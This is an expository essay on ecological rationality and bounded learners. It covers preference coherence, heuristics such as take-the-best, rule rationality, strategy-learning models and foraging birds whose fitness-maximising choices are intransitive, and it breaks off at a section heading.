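# Ecological rationality and bounded learners: why choices learned in local environments need not fit one utility function

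## What coherent choice requires, and why local learning might not produce it

A decision rule is ecologically rational to the degree that it succeeds because it fits the structure of the environment where somebody uses it. This idea bears on the familiar fact that one person often seems to apply different standards in different places. For example, a shopper might drive twenty minutes to a second supermarket to save $10 on a $50 basket of groceries, but not drive twenty minutes to a second dealer to save $300 on a $20,000 car. She treats twenty minutes as worth less than $10 when she buys groceries and more than $300 when she buys a car.

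Economists usually model a person as having one utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that she picks the option with the highest number. The shopper's two decisions don't fit any single price on her time. She seems to follow one rule for groceries and another for cars, and much human choice looks similar. One possible explanation is that people learn how to choose in separate local environments. A learner with limited memory, data and computing power could end up with rules that work where she learned them but conflict elsewhere. This would explain how people come to choose as they do, but not whether the shopper is right to forgo the $300. Assessing the explanation requires knowing what would make her choices consistent.

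### Preferences, utility and the rules of coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person ranks x above y. A utility function u assigns numbers to the options so that she prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). Only the order of the numbers matters here. If she likes plums best, then pears, then apples, the values 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences as well as 900, 7 and 0. Economists once took utility to be an amount of pleasure that drove choice. Since the early twentieth century, most have treated preferences as basic and the numbers as a record of them, so a person can have a utility function without calculating anything. Whether she has one depends on the pattern of her choices.

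Choices under risk need more than an order. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two gambles, each of which ends in a loss of €10 or a win of €20. The chance of losing is one half in the first and two thirds in the second. Expected utility weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

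If utility equals euros, the first gamble scores ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 and the second scores ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions chooses as if she were maximising such a sum. The first condition is that her preferences are complete (she can rank any two options or call them equal) and transitive.

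Transitivity is the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives an example in which a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls seem equally good to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue. Each comparison makes sense by itself, but no utility function fits all three, because u(1) would have to exceed u(2), u(2) exceed u(3), and u(3) exceed u(1). *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, gives the general result that, on a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. One such function assigns each option the number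 of options that it is at least as good as.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the rule that adding a third option does not reverse the preference between the first two. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, but would take an apple if there were two. The second apple reverses his preference between taking an apple and taking nothing, so he breaks the rule. The Columbia notes pair a closely related condition with one on ties. Under the first, an option that is best in a large set stays best in any smaller set that still contains it. Under the second, if two options tie for best in a small set, then in any larger set that contains it, either both are best or neither is. Choices from all the subsets of a finite collection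 fit a single ranking exactly when they satisfy both conditions.

Procedural invariance is the rule that equivalent ways of asking for a preference, such as choosing and pricing, give the same ranking. Arkes and colleagues describe the classic violation, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971. One gamble offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, and the other offered an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. The first pays about $3.86 on average and the second about $3.85. Many people preferred to play the first gamble but put a higher price on the second, so if choices and prices both reveal preferences, they preferred each gamble to the other.

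A person's choices or beliefs are coherent when they agree with one another as rules like these require. The rules all compare one choice with another, and none of them measures how well the person fares.

### Mind and environment

Fully coherent choice requires a lot of information and computation. Herbert Simon noted that a player who applied the textbook method of game theory to chess would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out to define rational behaviour for organisms with the information and computing capacity they actually have, a programme he later named bounded rationality. Its best-known idea is satisficing, in which the chooser sets an aspiration level, looks through the options, and stops at the first one that reaches it. Someone who wants a two-room flat for under $1,500 a month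 takes the first one she finds, and never learns how she would have ranked the flats she didn't visit.

Simon remarked in the same paper that one can approach choice from the side of the organism or of its environment. He later likened the two to the blades of a pair of scissors, which cut only together. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer built a research programme on that image. He writes in *The rationality wars* (2024) that some economists had come to use Simon's term "bounded rationality" to mean optimisation under constraints, while students of cognitive bias used it to mean irrationality. He therefore introduced "ecological rationality" for the study of which rules succeed in which environments. Many of these rules are heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality draws a comparison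 with how birds feed. Where insects crowd the plants and few are in flight, a bird that picks its prey off leaves does better than one that catches it in the air, but neither method is better in general.

Incoherent people can have more success of this sort than coherent ones. Arkes and colleagues illustrate this with beliefs about HIV. Suppose one person puts the probability that HIV causes AIDS at 1% and the probability that it does not at 99%. These beliefs are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%. Another person puts the same probabilities at 99.9% and 1%, which is incoherent because they add up to 100.9%, but this person is far closer to the truth and would support the right treatment. David Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, that thinkers with limited resources face a general trade-off between accuracy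 and coherence, comparable to the better-known trade-off between accuracy and effort.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond first contrasted coherence with what he called correspondence, the accuracy of a judgement about some fact. Later authors stretched correspondence to cover speed, economy of effort and even reproductive success. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, thinks that the terms have become too blurred to be useful, and proposes asking instead whether the organism follows the relevant norm and whether it reaches its goal. The question about goals suits choices better than accuracy does, because a taste for plums cannot be true or false, but we can still judge a rule for buying groceries by whether it saves or wastes money.

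### The argument from local learning

A bounded learner is a person, animal or program that learns from feedback with limited data, memory and computation. Its learning context consists of the options, outcomes and conditions in which it learned a given value or rule. The argument for expecting such a learner to be incoherent is as follows.

1. Feedback corrects a learner only on the choices that it actually faces.
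2. With limited data and memory, it stores what is good enough for those choices, and no full ranking of everything.
3. Options from different contexts seldom meet in a single choice, so disagreements between contexts bring no correction.
4. The stored values and rules can therefore conflict when such options do meet.

Suppose the shopper's baskets always cost about $50. She might have learned to make the drive whenever it saves her a fifth of the price, or whenever it saves her $10. Both rules lead to the same choices at the supermarket, so her weekly shopping can't show which one she has learned. But for a $20,000 car, she would want $4,000 off under the first rule, while under the second she would drive to save $300. She buys a car only once in several years, and when she does, nobody shows her what her grocery rule would have implied.

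The first step is close to true by definition for a creature that learns only by trial and error. But people also learn from instruction, imitation and reflection. A parent who keeps repeating that a dollar is a dollar can correct a child in a way that no single purchase would. How much of human choice depends on feedback from the person's own past choices is an empirical question.

The second step is entirely empirical. It is somewhat plausible, because most decisions do not require a full ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a person who must pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best need not order the other four. But limited memory could also favor general rules, since one rule such as "twenty minutes are worth $10" takes up less memory than a separate rule for every kind of shop. For the conclusion to follow, local rules must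 also be easier to learn from small samples or perform better where the learner uses them.

The third step depends on the environment. People can go most of their lives without having to compare some options. But money and time are involved in almost every setting, and each occasion is a chance to notice a discrepancy in how one values them. Other people may also notice the discrepancy first and profit from it, in which case the learner may discover it through the loss.

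The fourth step is only that conflict can occur. This is logically correct, but conflict requires more than separate learning. Suppose that someone has learned to rank wines in one setting and novels in another, and has never compared a wine with a novel. Her two rankings cannot contradict each other, because a single utility function can represent both, for example by placing every wine above every novel. A contradiction requires some overlap between the contexts, either a shared option or a shared measure such as the shopper's minutes and dollars. Without overlap, the learner has a gap in her preferences, and what she has learned does not determine how she will fill it. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people construct an overall preference when they are asked for it. If so, the answer may depend on the form of the question, which would violate procedural invariance.

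Even a learner who tries to reconcile her standards may fail. The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no method of combining several rankings into one can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and always yield a complete and transitive result. Suppose three standards rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three standards place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A, so following the majority produces a cycle even though each ranking is transitive. The theorem concerns different aspects of one decision, such as the cost and the looks of a building. It applies to standards learned in different contexts only where those standards rank the same options.

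### Three things the claim might mean

A person's choices can fail to fit one utility function because they are incoherent within a single context. Standing at one shelf, the shopper might prefer cereal A to B, B to C, and C to A. Local learning gives no particular reason to expect such a cycle. If anything, repeated experience at the same shelf should remove it, at least where it leaves her worse off.

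The four steps predict cross-context incoherence, in which choices are consistent within each context but contradict one another when the person compares options from different contexts. The shopper may choose consistently among groceries and among cars, yet still put incompatible prices on her time.

Her choices could also be coherent if the context counts as one of their inputs. The polite dinner guest, for example, always follows the same rule, taking the last item only after everyone else has had one, but the rule gives different results with one apple and with two. Arkes and colleagues conclude that inconsistent behaviour need not come from an inconsistent strategy, and that an observer cannot tell whether choices are rational without knowing the person's values or rules. A defender of the single utility function can similarly argue that the shopper may hate car dealers.

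Watching her in each shop separately will not show which description is right. A transfer test, which presents what someone learned in one context in a new combination or setting, is more likely to. For example, an observer could ask her to choose between two twenty-minute errands, one that saves $10 on groceries and one that saves $300 on a car. If both errands took place at the same desk, her dislike of showrooms would no longer matter. If she then chose the groceries while still preferring more money to less, she would be giving up $290 for no reason the observer could identify.

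The rules of coherence apply to the preferences a person holds at one moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality cites work by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, who re-examined the evidence for intransitive preferences and found that many experiments had failed to distinguish inconsistency at one time from changes in preference over time. A shopper who buys groceries in March and a car in June may have become richer or busier in between, and a study that compares the two purchases has to rule that out.

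### Rule rationality

In *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (2008) gives the broadest version of the idea that a generally good rule can fail in particular situations. He contrasts two ways of maximising utility. Under act rationality, a person considers each situation s separately and picks the act a with the highest utility u(a, s). Under rule rationality, she picks the rule r with the best average result, where a rule assigns an act r(s) to every situation in which she applies it. That is, she maximises the sum of p(s) × u(r(s), s) over those situations, where p(s) is the frequency of situation s.

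If every conceivable rule were freely available, choosing the best rule would be the same as choosing the best act in each situation, because one of the rules is "do the best thing in each situation". The two differ because the rules people use are coarse. Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, describe them as rules of thumb that group different games together, and study what a player gains when an opponent can see that she follows one.

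Aumann's example is his fellow laureate Reinhard Selten, who lived in Germany and carried an umbrella in all weathers, even in the Negev desert in summer. To see how this could be sensible, suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying the umbrella lowers Selten's utility by 1 unit a day and a soaking lowers it by 10. He spends 95% of his days in Germany, where it rains without warning on three days in ten, and 5% in the desert, where it never rains. Leaving the umbrella at home lowers his utility by an average of 3 units a day in Germany and by nothing in the desert.

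| Policy | Average daily cost |
|---|---|
| Never carry | 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85 |
| Always carry | 1.00 |
| Decide correctly in each place | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, plus the cost of deciding |

Deciding case by case improves on "always carry" by only 0.05 a day. If the effort of thinking about the weather outweighs that gain, the crude rule is the best policy overall, even though it gives the wrong answer every day in the desert. If Selten moved there permanently, he would lose 1 a day for no benefit. Aumann thinks a person in that position would probably update the rule in time.

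As Aumann tells it, the entomologist Andreas Bertsch released young bees among blue and yellow artificial flowers and put nectar only in the blue ones. After some weeks he switched the nectar to the yellow flowers, but the bees kept visiting the blue ones until they starved. Aumann's explanation is that bees learn which flowers to visit during a short period early in life, which works well in a meadow, where flowers that give nectar in the second week go on giving it. The story fits the four steps closely, but it is weak evidence because Aumann (2017) lists the experiment as unpublished in the slides for a later lecture, *Rule Rationality*.

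The ultimatum game has a much larger literature. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. In the version that Aumann describes, from the early 1980s, two strangers who would never deal with each other again had 100 German marks to divide, and responders turned down offers of 20 marks. Aumann thinks they were following the rule "don't let people kick you in the stomach", which protects a person's reputation in ordinary life, though in an anonymous laboratory there is no reputation to protect. If a student asked him for advice, he would say to take the 20 marks, but he admits that he might not do so himself.

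However, rejected offers do not show that anyone learned this rule, because a responder who simply enjoys punishing meanness would behave in the same way. Aumann accepts that pride and the wish for revenge play a part, and regards them as the mechanism that carries out the rule. His 2008 lecture allows that rules may come from learning, evolution or copying, but his later statements emphasise evolution. *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) attributes the failures of behavioural rules to evolution working on common situations and not on contrived ones, and Aumann (2025) repeats the point in *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*. The argument from local learning is narrower because it requires the rule to come from the chooser's own experience.

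Rule rationality also depends heavily on which situations one averages over. With enough freedom to choose them, one can make almost any habit look like the best rule and dismiss any failure as an unusual case. The idea becomes testable when researchers specify in advance where the chooser learned the rule and how often each situation occurred there, then predict in which new situations the rule will fail.

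## Simple rules that suit one environment

Psychologists have tested whether simple local rules can compete with more general methods mainly by studying predictions, which are easy to score because they turn out right or wrong. Although a prediction is not a preference, many choices depend on predictions. For example, a bank officer who wants to lend to the safer of two companies must first judge which is safer.

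### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a heuristic that Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996. It predicts which of two objects has the higher value on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, which are facts that tend to go with a high or a low value. In the usual version, a cue is 1 if it points to a high value and 0 if it does not. The rule has three steps:

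1. Look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that discriminates, which means that one object has a 1 and the other does not.
3. Predict that the object with the 1 has the higher value.

If no cue discriminates, the person guesses. The validity of a cue is the share of correct predictions that it gives by itself:

v = R / (R + W)

Here R and W are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, counting only the pairs in which the cue discriminated.

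Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, apply the rule to homelessness in American cities. Rent control was the most valid cue, at 0.90. In nine out of ten pairs where only one city had rent control, that city had the higher rate of homelessness. Four of the cities looked like this:

| Cue, in order of validity | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
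|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Homeless people per million* | *10,526* | *6,618* | *5,024* | *2,671* |

Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so the first cue does not discriminate between them. Chicago has few vacant homes and New Orleans does not, so the search stops at that cue and the rule correctly predicts Chicago. The climate cue points to New Orleans, but someone following the rule would never look it up. For New York and Chicago, the search stops at rent control and the rule wrongly predicts New York. The rule gets the other four pairs right.

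Take-the-best never lets later cues outweigh an earlier one, so it gives the same answers as a points system in which the six cues are worth 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each number is larger than all the later ones combined. Los Angeles scores 63, New York 62, Chicago 23 and New Orleans 14. With a fixed order of cues, the predictions fit a single ranking and can't form a cycle. They can conflict if a person learns one order among American cities and another among German ones, and then has to compare cities from both countries.

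Minimalist, a cruder version of the rule, looks up the cues in random order. It can produce cycles even within one environment because it may compare each pair of options on a different cue, as the buyer of Christmas ornaments compared each pair of boxes on a different ball.

### A contest over 20 environments

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared these rules with two methods that use every cue. Multiple regression gives each cue a weight, chosen to fit the known data as closely as possible, and adds up the weighted cues. Tallying just counts the cues in favour of each object. The 20 data sets covered such things as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and drop-out rates in Chicago high schools. They had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. Each method learned from one half of the objects and then made predictions about the other half. Todd and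 Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the data used to fit it, but it lost nine points of accuracy on new data, while take-the-best lost four. Minimalist came within three points of regression on new data, although its answers may not be transitive.

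The three-point lead of take-the-best over regression is less impressive than it looks. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics*, points out that only two of the data sets had more than 100 objects and many had between 10 and 30, which put regression at a disadvantage. Regression was also limited to yes-or-no cues, and when it could use the actual quantities, the two methods tied at 76%. A Bayesian network, a far more complex statistical model, beat take-the-best by about three points. Still, the argument from local learning requires only that someone who looks up two or three facts can do about as well as someone who weighs all the available facts.

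### Why a simple rule can predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the result with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose a method learns from many samples of the same environment. Bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, which keeps its bias low, but it also fits chance patterns in each sample, which raises its variance.

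Suppose a shopper has just moved to a new town and wants to predict how much she will save on each trip to the cheaper supermarket. With invented numbers, say the true average is $12 and single trips vary around it with a standard deviation of $6. She could assume $10, the figure from her old town. This is always $2 too low, so the squared bias is 4, and the variance is zero because she never revises the figure. Or she could average the savings on her trips so far, which gives no bias but a variance of 36/n after n trips. Under either method, noise in single trips adds another 36 to the expected squared error.

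| Past trips | Error if she assumes $10 | Error if she uses the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 | 0 + 36 + 36 = 72 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 + 9 + 36 = 45 |
| 9 | 40 | 0 + 4 + 36 = 40 |
| 36 | 40 | 0 + 1 + 36 = 37 |

For her first eight trips, the fixed figure gives better predictions than averaging, even though it is wrong. But if the true average in the new town were $30, the squared bias would be 400, and averaging would be better from the first trip on. The fixed figure helps only in places similar to the one it came from.

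Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with temperatures. They invented a place where the temperature over the year follows a cubic curve, drew 30 noisy observations, and fitted polynomials of various degrees. A quadratic predicted better than a polynomial of degree ten, even though only the latter can match a cubic curve, because the more flexible polynomial also fitted the random errors in the sample.

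Take-the-best reduces variance by treating each cue separately. Regression also has to estimate how much the cues overlap, such as how often rent control and a shortage of vacant homes occur together, and a small sample gives poor estimates of this. To test this explanation, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a version that differs only in the order of the cues. The altered version ranks each cue by how well it predicts in the pairs that earlier cues left undecided, so it accounts for overlap. When the task was to judge which of two German cities is larger, the altered version was about as accurate on new cities as several machine-learning methods, all of which did worse than take-the-best. This comparison is stronger evidence than the contest, where the competing methods differed in many ways at once.

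### Which environments favour the rule

Take-the-best suits environments in which the importance of the cues falls off steeply, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. No weighted sum of the cues can do better there if the learner has put them in the right order. Gigerenzer and colleagues found such weights in 4 of the 20 data sets. The rule also tends to do well when cues are scarce relative to the number of objects. It takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no cues to give each of N objects its own profile, and cues count as scarce when there are no more than that, which means six or fewer for 64 objects. In most environments with scarce cues and fewer than 1,000 objects, take-the-best is more accurate than tallying. Overlap between cues also helps, because a person who stops early misses little if the second cue mostly repeats the first.

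Tallying has the advantage when many cues have similar strength, because several weak cues can then correct a mistake that the strongest would cause. Noise generally favours simple rules. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) write in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that, other things equal, a simple rule is more likely to match or beat a complex one when there is more uncertainty.

Large samples usually help flexible methods, but it is hard to say how large they must be. On the German cities, take-the-best outperformed the machine-learning methods at every sample size. On house prices, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) found in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100. Their test was somewhat easier for regression than the original contest because they split pairs of houses, rather than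 individual houses, between training and test data. A house in the test could therefore have appeared in training, paired with a different house.

Theoretical results showing that a rule fits an environment also don't guarantee that it will predict well from a sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated an environment with steeply declining weights and uncorrelated cues, where take-the-best has no bias. The version of take-the-best that allows for overlap between cues still predicted better, because its variance was lower. A person could hardly tell in advance which version would predict better.

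Small samples also affect decisions about money. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison of 15 ways to spread an investment over several assets, on seven investment problems. Fourteen of them used ten years of past returns to calculate the best portfolio. The other divided the money equally, which requires no data. None of the 14 consistently earned more than the equal split. The economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for working out how to calculate an optimal portfolio, used the equal split for his own retirement savings.

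### Learning which rule to use

If different rules work best in different environments, a person who moves between environments could do well by keeping several. Gigerenzer and Brighton draw this conclusion and call the collection an adaptive toolbox. They argue that a single general-purpose method with many adjustable parts would have high variance whenever data are sparse. But a person with several rules also needs experience to learn which one to use where.

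Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed a theory of how people do it, called strategy selection learning. Its main idea is that reward strengthens whole strategies, in the way that older theories of learning applied to single actions. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, sets out the equations. Each strategy i has an expectancy q(i), and the probability of using it on trial t is its share of the total:

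p_t(i) = q_t(i) / [q_t(1) + q_t(2) + … + q_t(N)]

After each trial, the payoff r is added to the expectancy of the strategy that the person used:

q_t(i) = q_{t−1}(i) + r_{t−1}(i)

The expectancies of the other strategies stay the same. The initial expectancy of strategy i is q₁(i) = r_correct × w × β_i, where r_correct is the payoff for a correct answer, β_i is the person's initial leaning towards strategy i, and w determines how slowly later experience overrides that leaning.

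Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. They could look up six cues about each company for free, such as its profitability and its employees' qualifications. For the first 24 pairs they received no feedback, and about 30% of their choices agreed with take-the-best. After that they were told whether each answer was correct. Take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90% of the time for one group, while a weighted sum of all the cues did so for the other. The share of choices that agreed with take-the-best then rose in the first group and fell in the second, although nobody had told the participants about either strategy. Rieskamp reports that, across his studies with Otto, the theory predicted people's choices with average probabilities of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.79,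 compared with 0.5 for guessing between two companies.

The experiment shows that feedback can lead people towards the rule that fits their environment. It doesn't show that one person can hold two rules, because each group received only one pattern of feedback. To find incoherence across contexts, an experimenter would have to train the same people in both environments and then ask them to compare a company from one with a company from the other.

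Rieskamp's reanalysis of a study by Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks suggests that people bring rules from elsewhere. The 24 participants earned 7 pence each time they correctly predicted which of two shares would be more profitable, and they could buy up to six cues at 1 penny each. Someone who bought all six could earn at most 1 penny per prediction, while blind guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who had worked this out would have bought few cues from the start. Yet the estimated initial leaning was 0.59 towards the weighted sum and 0.41 towards take-the-best, and 14 of the 24 participants initially favoured the weighted sum. They moved towards take-the-best only with experience.

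With this study's estimates of r_correct = 7 and w = 18, take-the-best starts with an expectancy of about 52 and the weighted sum with about 74. If a person earns 7 pence from take-the-best ten times and nothing from the other strategy, the expectancy of take-the-best rises to 122, and the probability of using it goes from 41% to 62%. After 100 such successes, its expectancy is 752. If the environment then changes so that only the weighted sum pays, that strategy needs 97 successes to catch up. People will therefore keep using a rule that has long worked in one environment for some time after they move to another. Rieskamp uses the theory to explain why participants in a study by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer adapted only slowly when the environment changed.

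People can also switch rules without feedback. One simple rule is to assume that if you recognise only one of two cities, that city is the larger. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a study by Rüdiger Pohl on Swiss cities, in which 89% of participants relied on recognition to judge population, for which it is a good guide. Only 54% relied on it to judge a city's distance from Interlaken, in the centre of Switzerland, a task for which it is almost useless. The participants must have had some idea of where recognition helps, and people who can tell this in advance are less likely to use a rule in the wrong setting.

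### Does this take separate rules?

All of these studies infer strategies from what people choose and which information they look up. Rieskamp acknowledges that a model without separate strategies might explain the same behaviour better. Two lines of work make this a serious possibility.

The first reinterprets the heuristics as extreme cases of a single method. In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possibility is before any data arrive, and revises it in the light of the data. Parpart and colleagues start from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w to minimise

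‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the outcomes y, given the cues X. The second penalises large weights, and a larger θ corresponds to a stronger prior belief that the weights lie close to zero. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner already knows which direction each cue points in. With a very weak prior, this model is close to ordinary regression. As the prior grows stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and become equal to one another. Only their relative sizes affect which object wins a comparison, so the model becomes tallying. A second model, with a prior that suppresses information about the overlap between cues, becomes take-the-best in the limit if only the strongest cue is used to decide.

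Parpart and colleagues then ran both models on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on every data set, at every sample size they tried. Ignoring information can therefore beat ordinary regression, but giving that information less weight works better still. In the first model, ordinary regression even beat tallying, because both were now given the direction of every cue. In the contest, regression had to estimate the directions and sometimes got them wrong. Part of the apparent advantage of simplicity therefore came from prior knowledge.

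This is a strong objection to the claim that ignoring information is best, but a weaker one to the argument from local learning. The right strength of the prior depends on the environment, so a learner still has to get it from somewhere, and a prior that suits one environment may mislead in another. Parpart and colleagues also leave open whether the brain can carry out the intermediate calculations. If it cannot, people may use heuristics to approximate them with less computation.

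The second line of work uses no hand-written rules. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, call their method ecologically rational meta-learned inference. They asked a language model, Claude 2, to invent everyday prediction problems, such as predicting a person's weight from calorie intake, and then to supply plausible numbers for each. This gave them about 10,000 problems on relationships between two quantities, another 10,000 on sorting things into categories, and three sets of about 7,000 on choosing between two options. They checked that the problems resembled real data sets. For instance, about 75% of the relationships between two quantities were linear, and most of these sloped upwards.

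Next, Jagadish and colleagues trained neural networks on these problems by meta-learning. Meta-learning adjusts a network's connections over thousands of short tasks, rather than for a single task, so that the network gets better at learning a new task from its first few examples. After training, the connections stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new problem only through the examples in its input. The researchers then gave the networks the same problems that people had faced in 15 earlier experiments.

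Like people, the networks learned rising straight lines more easily than falling ones and made larger errors when predicting beyond the range of the examples. In one experiment, participants drew the curve they thought lay behind a scatter of points. When the curve had to extend beyond the points, the network's average squared distance from the human drawings was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a similar network trained on problems from a hand-written formula. The results on categories were less decisive. In one comparison, the network was the best model for an estimated 43% of participants, and an older statistical model was best for 41%.

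The experiments on choice are the most relevant to heuristics. In earlier work by Marcel Binz and colleagues, people who knew the order of importance of the cues tended to decide by one cue, as in take-the-best. Those who knew only the direction of each cue weighted them equally, as in tallying, and those who knew neither used a weighted combination. The networks did the same, although nobody had programmed either heuristic into them. Jagadish and colleagues measured how unequally each network weighted the cues, on a scale where 0 means all the weights are equal. The averages were 0.34 when the order was known, 0.07 when the direction was known and 0.18 when neither was.

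So behaviour that looks like a heuristic can come from a general learning procedure that has adapted to its environment. However, Jagadish and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three conditions. They told the language model to produce problems with ranked cues for one condition and problems with cues of known direction for another. Networks trained on hand-written problems for each condition showed the same three patterns, so these patterns are not evidence that everyday statistics matter. The study supports a single way of learning but does not show that one trained system can produce all of the behaviour. The method also largely leaves out limits on memory and attention, which are central to the idea of a bounded learner.

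Even a single network could make incoherent choices across contexts if it learned to weight the cues differently in two kinds of problem and never encountered a pair that combined the two kinds. But a person who used two separate rules would be consistent if both rules gave the same answer for every pair she had to judge.

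## Foraging animals whose best choices look inconsistent

The value of a meal depends on how hungry the eater is and on what it can expect to eat tomorrow. Biologists who study foraging, the search for food, build this into their models. They usually assume that natural selection has favoured animals that maximise something measurable, such as their chance of surviving the winter or the energy they gain per hour. Two models from a group of biologists and mathematicians around the University of Bristol show that even an animal that always maximises the same quantity might rank its options inconsistently.

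### Insurance against bad luck

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal can make intransitive choices even if it follows the strategy that maximises its fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing.

In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues explain why a foraging animal's best choices can look inconsistent. Feeding sites often differ in both the chance of finding food and the risk of meeting a predator. An animal with high energy reserves should feed where it is safe, and one with low reserves should go where it is most likely to find food. At intermediate reserves, the best site depends on the animal's risk of starving later. If today's sites will still be there tomorrow, that risk depends on which sites are available. A dangerous site with plenty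 of food lowers the risk even if the animal avoids it today, because the animal can go there in an emergency.

This example uses invented numbers and is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a bird needs one more meal to survive the winter. It visits one site a day and starves if its reserves run out before it finds that meal. The same sites are available every day.

| Site | Chance that a predator kills the bird | Chance of a meal if it escapes |
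|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 50% |
| C | 15% | 100% |

If the bird's reserves will last only one day, its chance of survival is 20% at A, 0.9 × 50% = 45% at B and 85% at C. It should prefer C to B and B to A, which is transitive. If the reserves will last two days, its chance of survival when it visits site i first is

(1 − mᵢ) × [pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × V]

Here mᵢ is the risk from predators, pᵢ is the chance of a meal, and V is the bird's chance of survival on the second day if it is still hungry. V is 0.85 if site C is available and 0.45 if only A and B are.

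| Sites available | Visiting the first | Visiting the second | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56 | 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.65 | B |
| B and C | 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.83 | 0.85 | C |
| A and C | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88 | 0.85 | A |

The bird should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Site A seldom has food, but a bird that can go to C tomorrow loses little by trying A today. If B is the only alternative, a day without food is much more dangerous, and the bird should go to B at once. The same cycle appears with three days of reserves. With four or more, the bird has enough reserves to try A first even when B is the only alternative, and its choices become transitive again.

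The choices also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. With only A and B open, a bird with two days of reserves should visit B. If C is also open, the bird should visit A instead, even though it does not go to C that day.

These results depend on the sites staying the same. If tomorrow's sites were independent of today's, V would be the same whichever pair the bird faced. The formula would then give each site a single number, so the choices could not form a cycle.

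The bird maximises its chance of survival throughout, without having to learn anything, and it ranks complete plans, such as "A today, then C if still hungry", consistently. An observer who recorded only which site it visited would see a cycle and might wrongly conclude that the bird had no stable goal or had learned conflicting rules.

### Foods that vanish

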